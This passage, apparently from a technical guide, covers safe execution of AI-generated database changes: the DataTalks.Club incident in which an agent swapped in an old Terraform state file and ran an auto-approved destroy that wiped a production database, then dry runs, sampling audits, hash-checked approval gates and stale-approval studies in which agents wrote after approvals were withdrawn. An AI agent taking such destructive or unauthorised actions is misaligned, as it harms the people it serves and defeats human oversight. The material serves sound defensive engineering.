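A team can save a Terraform plan to a file, inspect it and apply it later. Terraform then makes only the changes in the file, without asking for approval again. The file may contain passwords in readable form, so the team has to protect it. Without a saved file, `terraform apply` computes a new plan and waits for the user to type "yes". According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, the option `-auto-approve` skips this confirmation, even for deletions.

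### The DataTalks.Club incident

DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses on data and machine learning, lost its live database on 26 February 2026 after an AI agent used Terraform with the wrong state file. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was moving a new project's website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and had Anthropic's Claude Code run Terraform for him. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the new site to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, although the agent had advised him to keep them separate.

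Grigorev had recently changed computers. He assumed the state file was in online storage, but it was on the old machine. At about 10 p.m. the agent ran `terraform plan` and then started `terraform apply`, and Grigorev saw a long list of new objects. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled about a hundred where he had expected five or six. The agent was already applying the plan because he had turned off its permission checks. He stopped it and asked why there were so many. The agent answered that Terraform had no record of any existing objects. By then Terraform had created some duplicates.

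Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new objects with the old ones. He did not notice that the agent then unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the live course platform.

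The agent had trouble deleting some objects and proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner method. Grigorev thought this would remove only the remaining duplicates and let it run. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the live database, along with the network, servers and load balancers around it. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. AWS deleted the database's automatic backups at the same time. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS staff found a backup that he could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

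By Grigorev's account, the agent did run a plan, though some retellings say that nobody did. The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* begins with the restored state file and leaves out the earlier plan. The omission matters because the plan correctly showed that Terraform, with an empty state file, would create everything again, which it had started to do. Grigorev recognised from the length of the list that something was wrong, but there was no pause between the plan and its execution for him to act.

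The plan could not show why the state file was empty. The same list would have been correct for someone building the platform for the first time. The plan also could not show the live platform, which was missing from the file, or predict that the agent would later restore an older file.

The deletion had no separate preview. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* explains that `terraform plan -destroy` lists what would be deleted without deleting it. A plain `terraform destroy` also prints a list and waits for a "yes", but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command that caused the loss ran with automatic approval. A preview at that point would have listed the live database, though a hurried reader might still have missed it. Terraform had created the duplicates from the same description as the originals, so their names in the list could have been identical. The identifiers would then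 have been the surest way to tell them apart.

A deletion plan saved before the agent unpacked the archive would have covered only the duplicates. The earlier plan to create objects could not replace a deletion plan because it came from a different command and a different state file. Every destructive command needs its own preview, and a new one if the state file changes. Grigorev now reads each plan and runs the commands himself. He also moved the state file to online storage, turned on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform does not manage.

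### The database's estimate

A database can estimate how many rows a statement will touch. In PostgreSQL, the command for this is `EXPLAIN`:

```sql
EXPLAIN UPDATE products SET on_sale = false
WHERE supplier_id = 17;
```

Running EXPLAIN on an UPDATE statement makes PostgreSQL print its query plan for finding the matching rows, with an estimated number of rows for each step, without carrying out the update. According to PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN*, the estimates come from statistics on a random sample of the table, so they can change slightly whenever the database refreshes them.

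If supplier 17 has 200 products, the estimate should be near 200. Without the `WHERE` condition, it would be about 200,000, which is a clear sign that the scope is wrong. A program that reads only the top line of the output can wrongly report that an update changes nothing. In the manual's example of an update to 100 rows, that line gives the number of rows as 0, and the estimate of 100 appears on the line below.

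If the table is small enough to count quickly, an exact count from a read-only query is better evidence of how many rows a change will affect than the query planner's estimate. The estimate is more useful for judging how the database will do the work, for example whether it has to read the whole table to find 200 rows. It doesn't show the new values, whether they would break any rules, which triggers would run, or whether the change would have to wait for other users.

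Adding `ANALYZE` to `EXPLAIN` makes PostgreSQL execute the statement and report the real row counts and times, so an update or deletion takes effect as usual. Johnston pointed out to PostgreSQL's developers in *Explain Analyze (Rollback off) Suggestion* that the database often commits these effects immediately. A team that lets an agent run any command beginning with `EXPLAIN` has therefore given it a way to delete data, unless the agent's account cannot write.

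In the same discussion, Haas and Lane considered an option to undo the effects automatically. Haas warned that frequent use would make some database maintenance necessary sooner, since every trial would use up a transaction number. Lane noted that people who need this already do it by hand, by opening a transaction and rolling it back afterwards.

### Execution followed by rollback

A rolled-back trial runs the real statements on the real data, inspects the result and then cancels everything. The shop could use the table `proposed`, which holds its 40,000 changes, in the following way:

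```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT count(*) FROM campaign_products;

UPDATE products p
SET category = c.new_category, page_text = c.new_text
FROM proposed c
WHERE c.product_id = p.id;

SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;
SELECT count(*) FROM campaign_products;
ROLLBACK;
```

The database reports how many rows it updated, which should be 40,000. It also runs the triggers on the product table, and the team can see their effects before the rollback. If the discount campaign has 300 products at the first count and 6,500 at the second, the change has put 6,200 more products on discount, unless someone else edited the campaign in between.

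The trial needs the same write permission as the real run, and their code differs only in the last word, `ROLLBACK` or `COMMIT`, so the agent should not run the trial itself. A separate program can insert the locked changes into a fixed set of statements that always ends in a rollback, and give the agent only the results. This also prevents the agent from supplying its own script, in which a stray `COMMIT` would make the changes permanent before the final rollback. This kind of trial is unsuitable for MySQL statements that alter a table's structure, because they commit automatically.

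A dry run that rolls back its changes can appear to succeed when the real run would fail, because it skips any checks that happen only at commit. PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS* explains that a database can defer certain rules to the end of a transaction. This lets a program add an order before its customer, as long as both exist by the end. Running `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` before the rollback makes PostgreSQL check all the outstanding changes immediately.

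The trial also doesn't show what other programs do after the data changes. A search service might update its index after the commit, or a mailing program might message customers who follow a product. These programs respond only to committed changes, so the trial doesn't trigger them.

Other effects of the trial survive the rollback. If a trigger calls an outside service to send an email or charge a card, the database cannot undo that. PostgreSQL also does not roll back the counters it uses to number new records, so a number taken by a cancelled transaction stays used, according to its *Sequence Manipulation Functions*. If a trigger writes one numbered log entry per product, the trial leaves a gap of 40,000 in the log's numbering. This is usually harmless, but it could matter for a series that must have no gaps, such as invoice numbers. Before a trial, someone should check the triggers for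 outside calls and changes to counters.

Customers may notice the trial even though they can't see its changes. An update locks each row it changes until the transaction ends. Other users can still read the row but must wait to change it. If the shop keeps its stock figures in the product table and the trial takes three minutes, an order for one of the 40,000 products might take three minutes to go through. Zhao and colleagues describe how a missing index (a lookup structure that helps the database find rows) can make this worse, since the update then reads more rows and holds its locks longer. The shop can run the trial at a quiet hour and set a time limit, after which the database cancels it.

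A trial and a real run can also affect other users differently. In an example Llewellyn posted on a PostgreSQL mailing list, two sessions each try to add the value 1 to a column that must not contain duplicates. The second session waits for the first. When the first commits, the second fails because the value now exists, but it could have continued if the first had rolled back. A trial can therefore delay another user's work without revealing that the real run would make it fail.

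### Execution on a full copy

The team can commit the change on a copy of the database and examine all its effects. It restores a recent backup to a separate server, runs the change set there with the program that will later run it on the live system, and applies the same audit queries to the result. If it also connects a test version of the website to the copy, it can see the new pages as customers would. It can also practise restoring the old values. Customers don't have to wait, because the locks are on the copy.

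Grigorev's new backup routine creates such a copy each day. AWS makes a backup at 2 a.m., and about an hour later a program creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program runs a simple query to confirm that the database works, then stops it so that he pays only for storage. The routine also deletes the previous day's copy. He built this to test his backups and have a replacement ready, but he could also use the copy for dry runs. His database is small enough that he can also experiment with real data on his own computer.

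For larger databases, some hosting companies offer *branches*. A branch initially shares the original's stored data and keeps its own version of anything that changes. It can be ready in seconds because it does not require copying every row, and the team can delete it after the trial.

A small sample of the data can't replace a full copy for estimating how long a change will take. PostgreSQL may use a different method for a small table than for a large one, so according to its manual, results from toy tables cannot be assumed to apply to large ones. Even a full copy gives only a rough idea of the running time if it is on a weaker server. Unless the team simulates customers placing orders, the copy also doesn't show how long the change and other users would wait for each other's locks. A copy made from last night's backup will be missing any products added since then.

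Outside services make dry runs particularly difficult. If the test copy stays connected to them, a trigger can email real customers during the test. Cutting the connections prevents this, but then the team can't see what those services would do. The usual compromise is a stand-in that records each request without acting on it. The record would show, for example, that the change tries to send 6,200 discount notices, but not whether the mail service would accept them.

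The copy must also be isolated so that a mistake there cannot affect the original. Before his accident, Grigorev had separate databases for testing and live use, but a single Terraform state file covered both, so one command deleted everything. In the interview, he said that with a larger team he would keep test and live systems in different AWS accounts. The agent can then have full write permission on the copy and no credential for the live database. This comes closest to making a preview both faithful and safe, although the copy contains the same personal data as the original and needs the same protection.

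Even a rehearsal on a full copy would put the shop's 40 children's garments under adult clothing without an error message, because the rehearsal would be following the instruction it was given, and the mistake is in that instruction. Somebody would have to open one of those pages and notice it.

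## Sample audits and the errors they miss

A dry run can show all 40,000 of the shop's new product pages, but few shops can spare the 333 hours it would take to read them. A sample audit cuts the reading to a few hundred or a few thousand lines. The reviewer's time is best spent on errors that no query can catch.

Automatic checks can miss many such errors. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), people judged 99 AI-proposed text edits that an automatic checker had passed, and found 13 of them invalid. Five changed what the text claimed, three changed how strongly it claimed it, four were incoherent and one removed the wrong passage. In a larger set of edits, a second checker from another AI provider passed 97% of those the first had passed. The two sets differ, but the figures suggest a second AI checker would have caught only a few of the 13.

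Sample audits come from *acceptance sampling*, which Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s. The US military used it for bullets in the Second World War. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that inspectors couldn't test every bullet because testing destroyed them, but skipping tests altogether risked failures in battle. Inspectors therefore tested a random sample and accepted or rejected the whole lot on the result. Checking a line of a change set doesn't destroy it, so the shop can check as many lines as it has time for.

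### What a clean sample proves

A clean sample is one in which the reviewer finds no errors. Suppose a change set has n lines, of which f are wrong, and the reviewer draws b different lines at random. If C(n, b) stands for the number of different samples of b lines that could come from n lines, the probability that the sample contains no errors is:

C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

The numerator is the number of samples that contain only correct lines, and the denominator is the number of all possible samples. In the shop's change set, the first line drawn is correct with probability 39,960/40,000, the second with probability 39,959/39,999, and so on. Multiplying the 100 fractions gives 0.905, so a sample of 100 lines misses all 40 errors about 90% of the time.

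A shortcut works for small error rates. A sample of 100 lines with an error rate of 0.1% contains 0.1 errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is about e^(−0.1), again 0.905. A 95% chance of at least one error requires an average of about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. That would take 3,000 of the shop's lines. The exact answer is slightly lower, about 2,890, because the reviewer never draws the same line twice.

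In practice the shop doesn't know that there are 40 errors, so it has to infer an upper limit on the error rate from a clean sample. By the *rule of three*, if b random items contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/b with 95% confidence. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives the exact sample sizes: 59 clean items to rule out an error rate above 5%, 299 for 1% and 598 for 0.5%.

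The table applies both calculations to the shop, at thirty seconds a line.

| Lines checked | Chance of missing all 40 errors | Errors that a clean sample still allows | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | about 1,200 | 50 minutes |
| 300 | 74% | about 400 | 2.5 hours |
| 1,500 | 22% | about 80 | 12.5 hours |
| 2,890 | 5% | about 40 | 24 hours |

A clean sample of 300 rules out a disaster, such as an AI that misread a tenth of the catalogue. But a shop with ten times as many errors as this one could also produce a clean sample of that size.

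If the reviewer finds an error, the limit rises quickly. One error in 300 lines suggests about 133 in the whole change set, and the true number could be as high as 630. The cause of the error may be more useful than the count. PCAOB, the US regulator for company auditors, tells them in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, to consider the nature and cause of each misstatement as well as its size. A reviewer who finds one child's coat under adult clothing and asks why could search for the same supplier's codes and find the other 39 errors within the hour.

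### The predictive value of pass

The 95% in the rule of three means that if the error rate were 3/b or higher, at most about 5% of random samples would be clean. It is not the chance that a change set with a clean sample is good, which also depends on how likely the change set was to be good before anyone checked it.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call this chance the *predictive value of pass*, or PVP. Their model has two kinds of AI output. A reliable one contains no errors, and an unreliable one contains f errors among n items. The reviewer checks b items at random, and the output passes if all of them are correct. If p is the probability that an output is reliable before the check, and q is the probability that an unreliable one passes, then:

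PVP = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Here q is the same fraction as before, C(n − f, b) / C(n, b).

Suppose a team receives 1,000 change sets of 10 lines each. Half have no errors and half have 2 each. A reviewer checks 5 lines of each set and passes it if those lines are correct. All 500 error-free sets pass, and so do about 110 of the faulty ones, so a set that passes has a 500/610, or 82%, chance of being error-free. If each set has 80 lines and the faulty ones still have 2 errors, about 440 faulty sets pass and the chance falls to 500/940, or 53%, barely above the 50% chance before the review.

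Bańka and Chudziak tested these predictions on FEVEROUS, a collection of factual claims labelled as supported or unsupported by evidence. For each combination of settings, they assembled 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable sets of claims and simulated 20 checks of each set. When unreliable sets contained 2 errors and each check covered 5 claims, sets of 10 passed 22% of the time and sets of 80 passed 88% of the time. Results were almost the same on a second collection of claims. Checking more claims helped, but slowly. In unreliable sets of 80 claims with 5 errors, raising the number checked from 3 to 10 lowered the pass rate from 82% to 50%.

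The close match with the formula is expected because the experiment draws its samples at random and uses the existing labels in place of a reviewer who makes no mistakes. It confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how well people check real AI output. The researchers also note that real errors can differ in importance and be related to each other. The experiment also gives every unreliable output the same number of errors, whereas a real one might have 3 or 3,000.

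A pass becomes weaker evidence as a change set grows, mainly when the number of errors stays fixed. When Bańka and Chudziak kept the error rate at 20% instead, the PVP fell only from 82% to 76% between sizes 10 and 80. The shop's errors come from one misread code list, so adding suppliers would not add errors. If the change set doubled to 80,000 lines with the same 40 errors, the shop would have to check about 5,770 lines instead of 2,890 for a 95% chance of finding one. If the errors also doubled, about 2,940 lines would be enough.

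A team can also use the model to calculate how many items it must check. With 2 possible errors and even odds beforehand, a reviewer must check 5 items out of 10, or 40 out of 80, for a PVP of at least 80%. For a PVP of at least 90%, the reviewer must check 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80.

The right PVP target depends on V, the gain from running a good change set, and L, the loss from running a bad one. Accepting is worthwhile when the PVP is at least L/(V + L). If a bad run would cost the shop nine times what a good run earns, it needs a PVP of 90%. If the shop believes that half of such change sets contain 40 errors, 100 clean lines raise the probability of a good one only from 50% to 52.5%, and it would need about 2,140 clean lines to reach 90%.

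The starting probability also matters a great deal. With 2,890 clean lines, the PVP is 95% if the shop started with even odds that the change set was good, but only 69% if it expected one good change set in ten. The best basis for the starting probability is a record of how earlier change sets from the same AI turned out, which a shop using a new model for the first time does not have.

### Convenient samples

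All of these figures assume a random sample, but a busy reviewer is more likely to read the file from the top. If the shop's change set is sorted by supplier, with an average of 400 lines each, the first 300 lines probably all belong to one supplier. If the errors are in another supplier's lines, the reviewer cannot find them. The first batch of a staged execution has the same weakness if the program takes the lines in order.

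The PCAOB standard requires that every item have an opportunity to be selected. An earlier version of the PCAOB rules added that auditors should ideally use a method that can select items from the entire period under audit, so a check of January's invoices would be a poor basis for judging the year. For the shop, one line of SQL draws a random sample:

```sql
SELECT * FROM proposed ORDER BY random() LIMIT 300;
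```

The team should draw the sample once and save it. Otherwise somebody can redraw it when the first sample looks tedious or contains an awkward case. The AI that wrote the change set should not choose the sample, since it could favour the lines it found easy.

A reviewer may also be unable to check some lines, for example because a product has no photograph and the supplier's website is down. Skipping these lines can hide errors, because the lack of good information may also have caused the AI to get them wrong. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor first considers whether the conclusion would change if all the unchecked items were wrong. If it would, the auditor must look for another way to check them. A reviewer who can't check six lines in a sample of 300 therefore can't yet treat the sample as free of errors.

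### Clustered errors

The shop's errors are concentrated at one supplier, but this doesn't change the chance that a simple random sample misses them, since each line is equally likely to be drawn. It does make the overall error rate of 0.1% misleading, because the rate for that supplier is higher and its customers would have good reason to complain.

AI errors often cluster because one misunderstanding can affect every similar item. *The Checking Problem* (2026) compared AI models on several kinds of office work. One model scored 92.7% overall but 31.9% on reconciliation, where it had to decide whether a statement balanced and, if not, by how much it was off. It did about as well as guessing on whether the statement balanced. A mixed sample of its work would have given little warning of this weakness.

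Averages can hide similar differences in automatic checkers. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) audited a program that flagged unsupported claims in AI answers to six kinds of prompt. The program scored 0.916 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. However, it wrongly flagged 2.6% of acceptable answers for one kind of prompt and 33.3% for another. These two figures rest on only 38 and 21 acceptable answers, and a statistical test could not rule out chance as the cause of the differences.

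The usual remedy is a *stratified sample*, in which the team divides the items into groups and samples each group separately. The shop could take 15 lines from each of its 100 suppliers, or 1,500 in total. In the change set, 40 of the faulty supplier's 200 lines are wrong, so the chance that all 15 lines sampled from that supplier are correct is C(160, 15) / C(200, 15), or about 3%. A simple random sample of 1,500 lines misses all the errors about 22% of the time.

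This improvement depends on choosing the right groups. If the AI had instead misread a label that every supplier uses, the 40 errors would be scattered, and checking 15 lines per supplier would again miss them about 22% of the time. If the faulty group had 400 lines instead of 200, with the same 40 errors, the stratified sample would miss them about 20% of the time. Finding no errors in a supplier's 15 lines is also weak evidence about that supplier, because it is still consistent with an error rate of up to 18%.

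Grouping by supplier is sensible for the shop because each supplier sends data in its own format, and a misread format affects many products at once. The shop could also group by product type or the age of the record, but combining all three would produce too many lines to check. Even 100 suppliers and 20 product types would give up to 2,000 groups, and 15 lines from each would be up to 30,000 lines.

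### Rare errors with large consequences

A simple random sample is as likely to include a given spelling mistake as a missing allergy warning. If only one of the 40,000 lines drops an allergy warning, a sample of 300 has a 0.75% chance of including it. The reviewer would need to check 38,000 lines to have a 95% chance, so sampling is the wrong method for an error that must not happen even once.

Under the PCAOB standard, auditors examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, and sample only the rest. Similarly, the shop could check every line about food, medicines and age-restricted products. Checking 600 such lines would take five hours. Rules such as "the new text must contain every warning in the old text" can reduce this work, but only a reader can tell whether a reworded warning is still clear.

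For the remaining lines, the shop can sample by consequence, checking best-selling products more heavily because more customers will see a mistake there. The drawback is that other products get fewer checks. Suppose the shop uses 1,000 of its 1,500 checks on the 2,000 best sellers and the other 500 on the remaining 38,000 lines. If the 40 garments are all slow sellers, the audit has about a 59% chance of missing all of them, compared with 22% for a simple random sample. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more harm an error on a popular page would do.

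An uneven sample also has to be weighted before the team can use it to estimate the total number of errors. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, searched records of AI test runs for flaws in the tests themselves. They deliberately included many records that an AI scanner had flagged, then gave each record a weight equal to the number of records it stood for. In the shop's sample, each best seller checked stands for 2 lines and each other line checked stands for 76. If the reviewer finds five errors among the best sellers and none elsewhere, the weighted estimate is 10 errors, compared with 133 without weights. Even if the 500 other lines checked are all clean, there could still be up to about 230 errors outside the best sellers, so the weighted estimate is also uncertain.

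In Crayton's audits, the program's flags for one kind of prompt were correct 67% of the time in a sample with many hard cases and 96% in a balanced sample. The hard sample was useful for finding failures but would have given a poor estimate of overall accuracy.

A team can also ask the AI how sure it is of each line and check the least certain ones first. This can save time if the AI tends to be less sure when it is wrong, but the team has to establish that first. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes a method that combines AI scores with human checks. It depends on how often the AI gives each score to correct and incorrect items, and measuring that in practice requires a trial set that people have already verified. *The Checking Problem* warns against judging the method by the confidence threshold that looks best in hindsight, because a reviewer has to choose the threshold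 before knowing where the errors are. In the shop's case, the AI took the codes for ordinary adult sizes, so it might be entirely confident about the 40 garments, and a reviewer who started with the least certain lines would reach those errors last.

### Errors overlooked within the sample

A reviewer can examine an item and still miss an error in it. Under the PCAOB standard, this is *nonsampling risk*, and it remains even if the auditor examines every item.

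In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), four people looked for usability defects in the same software, spending between 35 minutes and nearly three hours on it. Together they found 72 distinct defects, but each person found only 22% to 47% of them. The true shares were probably lower, since the total excludes defects that all four missed. A reviewer at the shop may do better, because comparing a product page with a list is easier than searching a screen for anything that might confuse a user.

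If reviewers notice half of the wrong lines they see, each of the shop's 40 errors has about a 3.6% chance of being drawn in a sample of 2,890 lines and noticed. The audit then misses all 40 about 23% of the time instead of 5%. To restore the 95% chance of catching at least one, reviewers would have to read about 5,770 lines, which takes 48 hours.

Mohl and colleagues made the same kind of allowance when planning their audit. To rule out a flaw rate above 5%, they needed 59 clean records if the checker found every flaw and 119 if it found half. They assumed their human reviewers would find 80%, which required about 75 records. The AI scanners were much less consistent, finding between 17% and 93% of the flaws depending on the type of flaw and whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the scanning. Newer models may be better, but this range is a reason to test an AI reviewer on the types of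 error it needs to catch before relying on it.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct the limit on the error rate from a clean sample by dividing it by the share of errors that the reviewer notices. If the reviewer notices half, the limit after 300 clean lines is 2%, or 800 errors, instead of 1%. Strictly, the share has to be a minimum that holds for every item. A reviewer might catch every spelling mistake but no misread size codes, which could average out at half, and the correction would then greatly understate how many size codes could be wrong. Someone who reads only the fluent new text has almost no chance of noticing that a garment is for children, so the shop should also show the reviewer the product's photograph and the supplier's description.

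The team can measure the share of errors a reviewer catches by planting known errors in the sample and counting how many the reviewer finds. It has to remove the planted errors before the change runs. Mohl and colleagues calculated that about 100 known errors would measure a true share of 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. Some of the artificial flaws these researchers made to develop their scanners were so obvious that the scanners almost always flagged them.

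A second reader can help too. If two people each independently notice half of the errors, together they notice three quarters. But if both lack the supplier's code list, they will miss the same garments.

### Products missing from the change set

A reviewer who samples only from the change set cannot find products that the AI left out, however large the sample. Auditors have a similar problem with unrecorded sales. Under the PCAOB standard, they should sample from a source that would include the missing items, such as shipping documents, and check whether each shipment has a matching recorded sale.

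Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that this limitation is unavoidable. In the shop's terms, their argument compares two catalogues with the same 40,000 proposed changes. In one, none of the other 160,000 products needed a change, and in the other, all of them did. An audit confined to the change set gives the same result for both, so it cannot set any useful limit on how many needed changes were missed.

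The shop's request named its suppliers, so the read-only audit already lists any omissions. A sample is necessary when no query can express the request. Suppose the shop had instead asked the AI to rewrite every misleading product page, and the AI had selected 40,000. The reviewer would need to sample the 160,000 pages the AI left alone. If the reviewer checked 300 of them and all were fine, about 1,600 of the rest could still be misleading.

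Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through a similar case, in which a program selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences as relevant to a topic. A reviewer checks 300 of the 70,000 rejected sentences and finds none relevant, so the program missed at most 853 relevant sentences. The reviewer also checks 500 of the selected sentences and finds 100 relevant, so the selection contains at least 4,983. The program therefore found at least 85% of the relevant sentences, with 95% confidence. If the reviewer had found one relevant sentence among the 300 rejected ones, the limit on missed sentences would have risen from 853 to 1,287.

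They also show that choosing the order of checks more cleverly cannot avoid most of this work. Without outside information about where the missing items are, the number of checks has to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the pool, even if the reviewer uses earlier results to choose each item. With a simple random sample, ruling out 100 or more missed pages among the shop's 160,000 would take about 4,720 checks that find no missed pages.

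### Using the same sample twice

Suppose the reviewer finds two errors in a sample of 300 lines, the AI corrects them, and the reviewer checks the same 300 lines again. The sample is now clean, but only because the AI corrected those two errors. The other 39,700 lines may be unchanged. Even if the AI also looked for similar mistakes there, rechecking the same sample won't reveal whether it found them.

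Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore separate the items used to improve a selection from those used to certify it. Once an audit's results have influenced the next version, that audit can't serve as evidence for it, and the team needs a fresh random sample. This applies even if the AI learns only that its change set failed, because the failure alone may influence what it changes.

Fresh samples leave a smaller problem because a bad change set may eventually pass by luck. A change set with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing an audit of 300 lines. If the AI makes minor corrections that leave the rate near 1%, and the shop audits ten versions in turn, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

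The shop can allow for this by deciding in advance how many attempts it will permit and making each audit stricter. Keeping the total risk at 5% over ten attempts limits each audit to a risk of 0.5%. This raises the number of clean lines needed to rule out an error rate above 1% from 299 to 528.

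## When the data or the change differs from what was approved

An audit, dry run or approval applies to a specific change set and to the data as it stood at the time. The time between that check and running the change is the *gap between check and use*. The data can change during the gap and make the approval stale. The command that runs can also differ from the one the reviewer approved, even if the data stays the same.

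*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this gap in AI agents. Its test collection, TOCTOU-Bench, is named after "time of check to time of use", the security term for the problem. It has 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, each with at least two steps. In 56 of them, an early step reads something, such as a calendar, and a later step assumes it hasn't changed. In the messaging tasks, an agent running GPT-4o took about 1.7 seconds between two such steps. If a person has to approve the change, the gap can last hours or days.

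Both failures occur in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 published security notices about since-fixed faults in three AI agent products. In 12, nothing had changed since the approval, but the approval did not cover what the product executed. For example, the approval screen left out some of a command's arguments. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a relevant change, such as an edit to the approved script. Thirteen of the notices concern one product, so the counts don't show how common each failure is. The two failures need different remedies. Comparing the approved command with the one about to run can reveal a hidden argument but not that an item has sold out, which requires rereading the data.

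### Fixing the change set and the approval

In many systems, an agent describes a change, a person approves it, and the agent then writes the command to make it. Because the model writes the change twice, the command can differ from what was approved. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested recent models on approved requests such as address changes and exchanges. The models left 68 of 3,300 requests unfinished, or about 2%. GPT-6.1 Sol accounted for 44 of these, Claude Haiku 5.5 for 18 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 6. In one case, the model confused the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order. In others, the models asked again for permission they already had. The models carried out none of a separate set of 300 refused requests.

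A 2% failure rate would affect 800 of the shop's 40,000 lines if the model had to write each one again after approval. The shop can avoid this risk by having the model write the change set once and a program execute the stored copy:

1. Software writes out the change set in full, including the address of the target database, and stores it where the agent can't edit it.
2. The software computes a *hash* of the file, a short code that serves as its fingerprint. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one letter in one product's text gives a completely different hash.
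3. The reviewer approves the change on the basis of audits and page previews made from this file. The approval record contains the hash, the reviewer's name and an expiry time.
4. Just before execution, the gate computes the hash again and refuses to continue if it differs from the approved one.
5. The gate marks the approval as used, so nobody can run the change set a second time.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system with these protections. The gate records a file's hash with the approval, and both the gate and the program that executes the file recompute the hash before the file runs. The second check is useful because someone could alter the file after the gate has checked it. Each approval can be used only once.

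A hash covers only the contents of the file. If a script calls a second script, somebody can rewrite the second one without changing the first one's hash. The effect of a line such as "use the supplier's default category" can also change while the hash stays the same, because it depends on the default when the line runs. The shop's change set avoids this by giving the exact new category and text for each product.

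The gate also has to find a single approval that meets every condition. Santos-Grueiro constructed a case in which a person approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone approves the change for that version but later withdraws the approval. The first approval is still open. A badly designed gate might check separately whether any approval is open and whether any approval names the current version. The change would pass both checks, although the only approval for version 8 has been withdrawn.

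### Who holds the permission to write

These checks protect the database only if the gate holds the credential for writing and the agent cannot read or use it.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters more with agents. Before agents, the person who approved a change to a program usually also put it into effect with their own login. Now an agent may have the login while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can make the change without waiting for approval. The paper notes that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and networks, but typically run commands where the user's credentials are accessible.

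They suggest several ways to separate the agent from the credential. The operating system can hide the credential from the agent's tools, or the network can allow only the gate to contact the live system. A service can also issue a short-lived token that works only for one approved change.

At the shop, the agent could have a read-only account and a way to submit change sets. The gate's account could read the product table and update only its category and page text columns. It could not delete rows or alter tables, which would limit the damage from a fault in the gate. The team must also prevent the agent from editing the gate's program, its rules or the approval records.

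### Rechecking at the moment of writing

A gate that runs exactly the approved file can still apply it to data that has changed. Telling the agent about the change helps but is not enough. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which somebody withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact partway through. Each model had 36 runs without notice of the change and 36 with notice. Without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 changes that were no longer authorised, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With notice, GPT completed one and Sonnet none. In another 36 runs per model, the models received no notice but had a tool for checking the current status. GPT nearly always used it and made two unauthorised changes, while Sonnet used it in a third of the runs and made 22.

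Sometimes the model cannot check for changes before a write runs. LangChain, a software kit for building agents, can pause for a person's approval before a tool runs. Santos-Grueiro found that it then runs the approved call without rereading the data or the approval policy. In 23 test runs, the owner changed something during the pause, and all 28 waiting writes took effect without valid authority. In matching runs, a check added at the moment of each write refused all 28. A more careful model would have made the same unauthorised writes, because the model did not run between the owner's change and the execution.

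Checking the result afterwards may not reveal the problem either. In three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval just before the first write. Four of the five models still made the change in every run. They received full marks because the scoring compares only the final database with the expected one. The shop would have the same problem if its final verification only compared the database with the change set.

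One remedy is to shorten the gap between reading and acting. Lilienthal and Hong combined the tools for these two steps, which cut the gap in messaging tasks from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. Together with two other defences, this reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence only from 12% to 8%, and the experiments used an old model.

A database can close the gap for the row it is writing by testing and changing it in a single statement. The gate first loads the `proposed` table from the approved file, then runs:

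```sql
UPDATE products p
SET category = c.new_category, page_text = c.new_text
FROM proposed c
WHERE c.product_id = p.id
  AND p.category = c.old_category
  AND p.page_text = c.old_text;
```

The last two conditions skip any product whose category or text is no longer what the AI read. If another program is changing a row at that moment, PostgreSQL waits for it to finish and, under its default setting, tests the conditions again on the new values. If the statement updates 39,998 rows instead of 40,000, two products no longer match and need to be reviewed again.

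Websites have a similar mechanism. A server can tag each version of a page, and a program can send the tag back with an edit so that the server refuses the edit if the page has changed. An agent that clicks through a browser may not have this protection. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes tests of ten browser agents in which a page could change between the agent's plan and its action. The survey identifies permission that is "checked once and trusted forever" as a recurring cause of security failures in agents.

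### The ShiftGuard experiments

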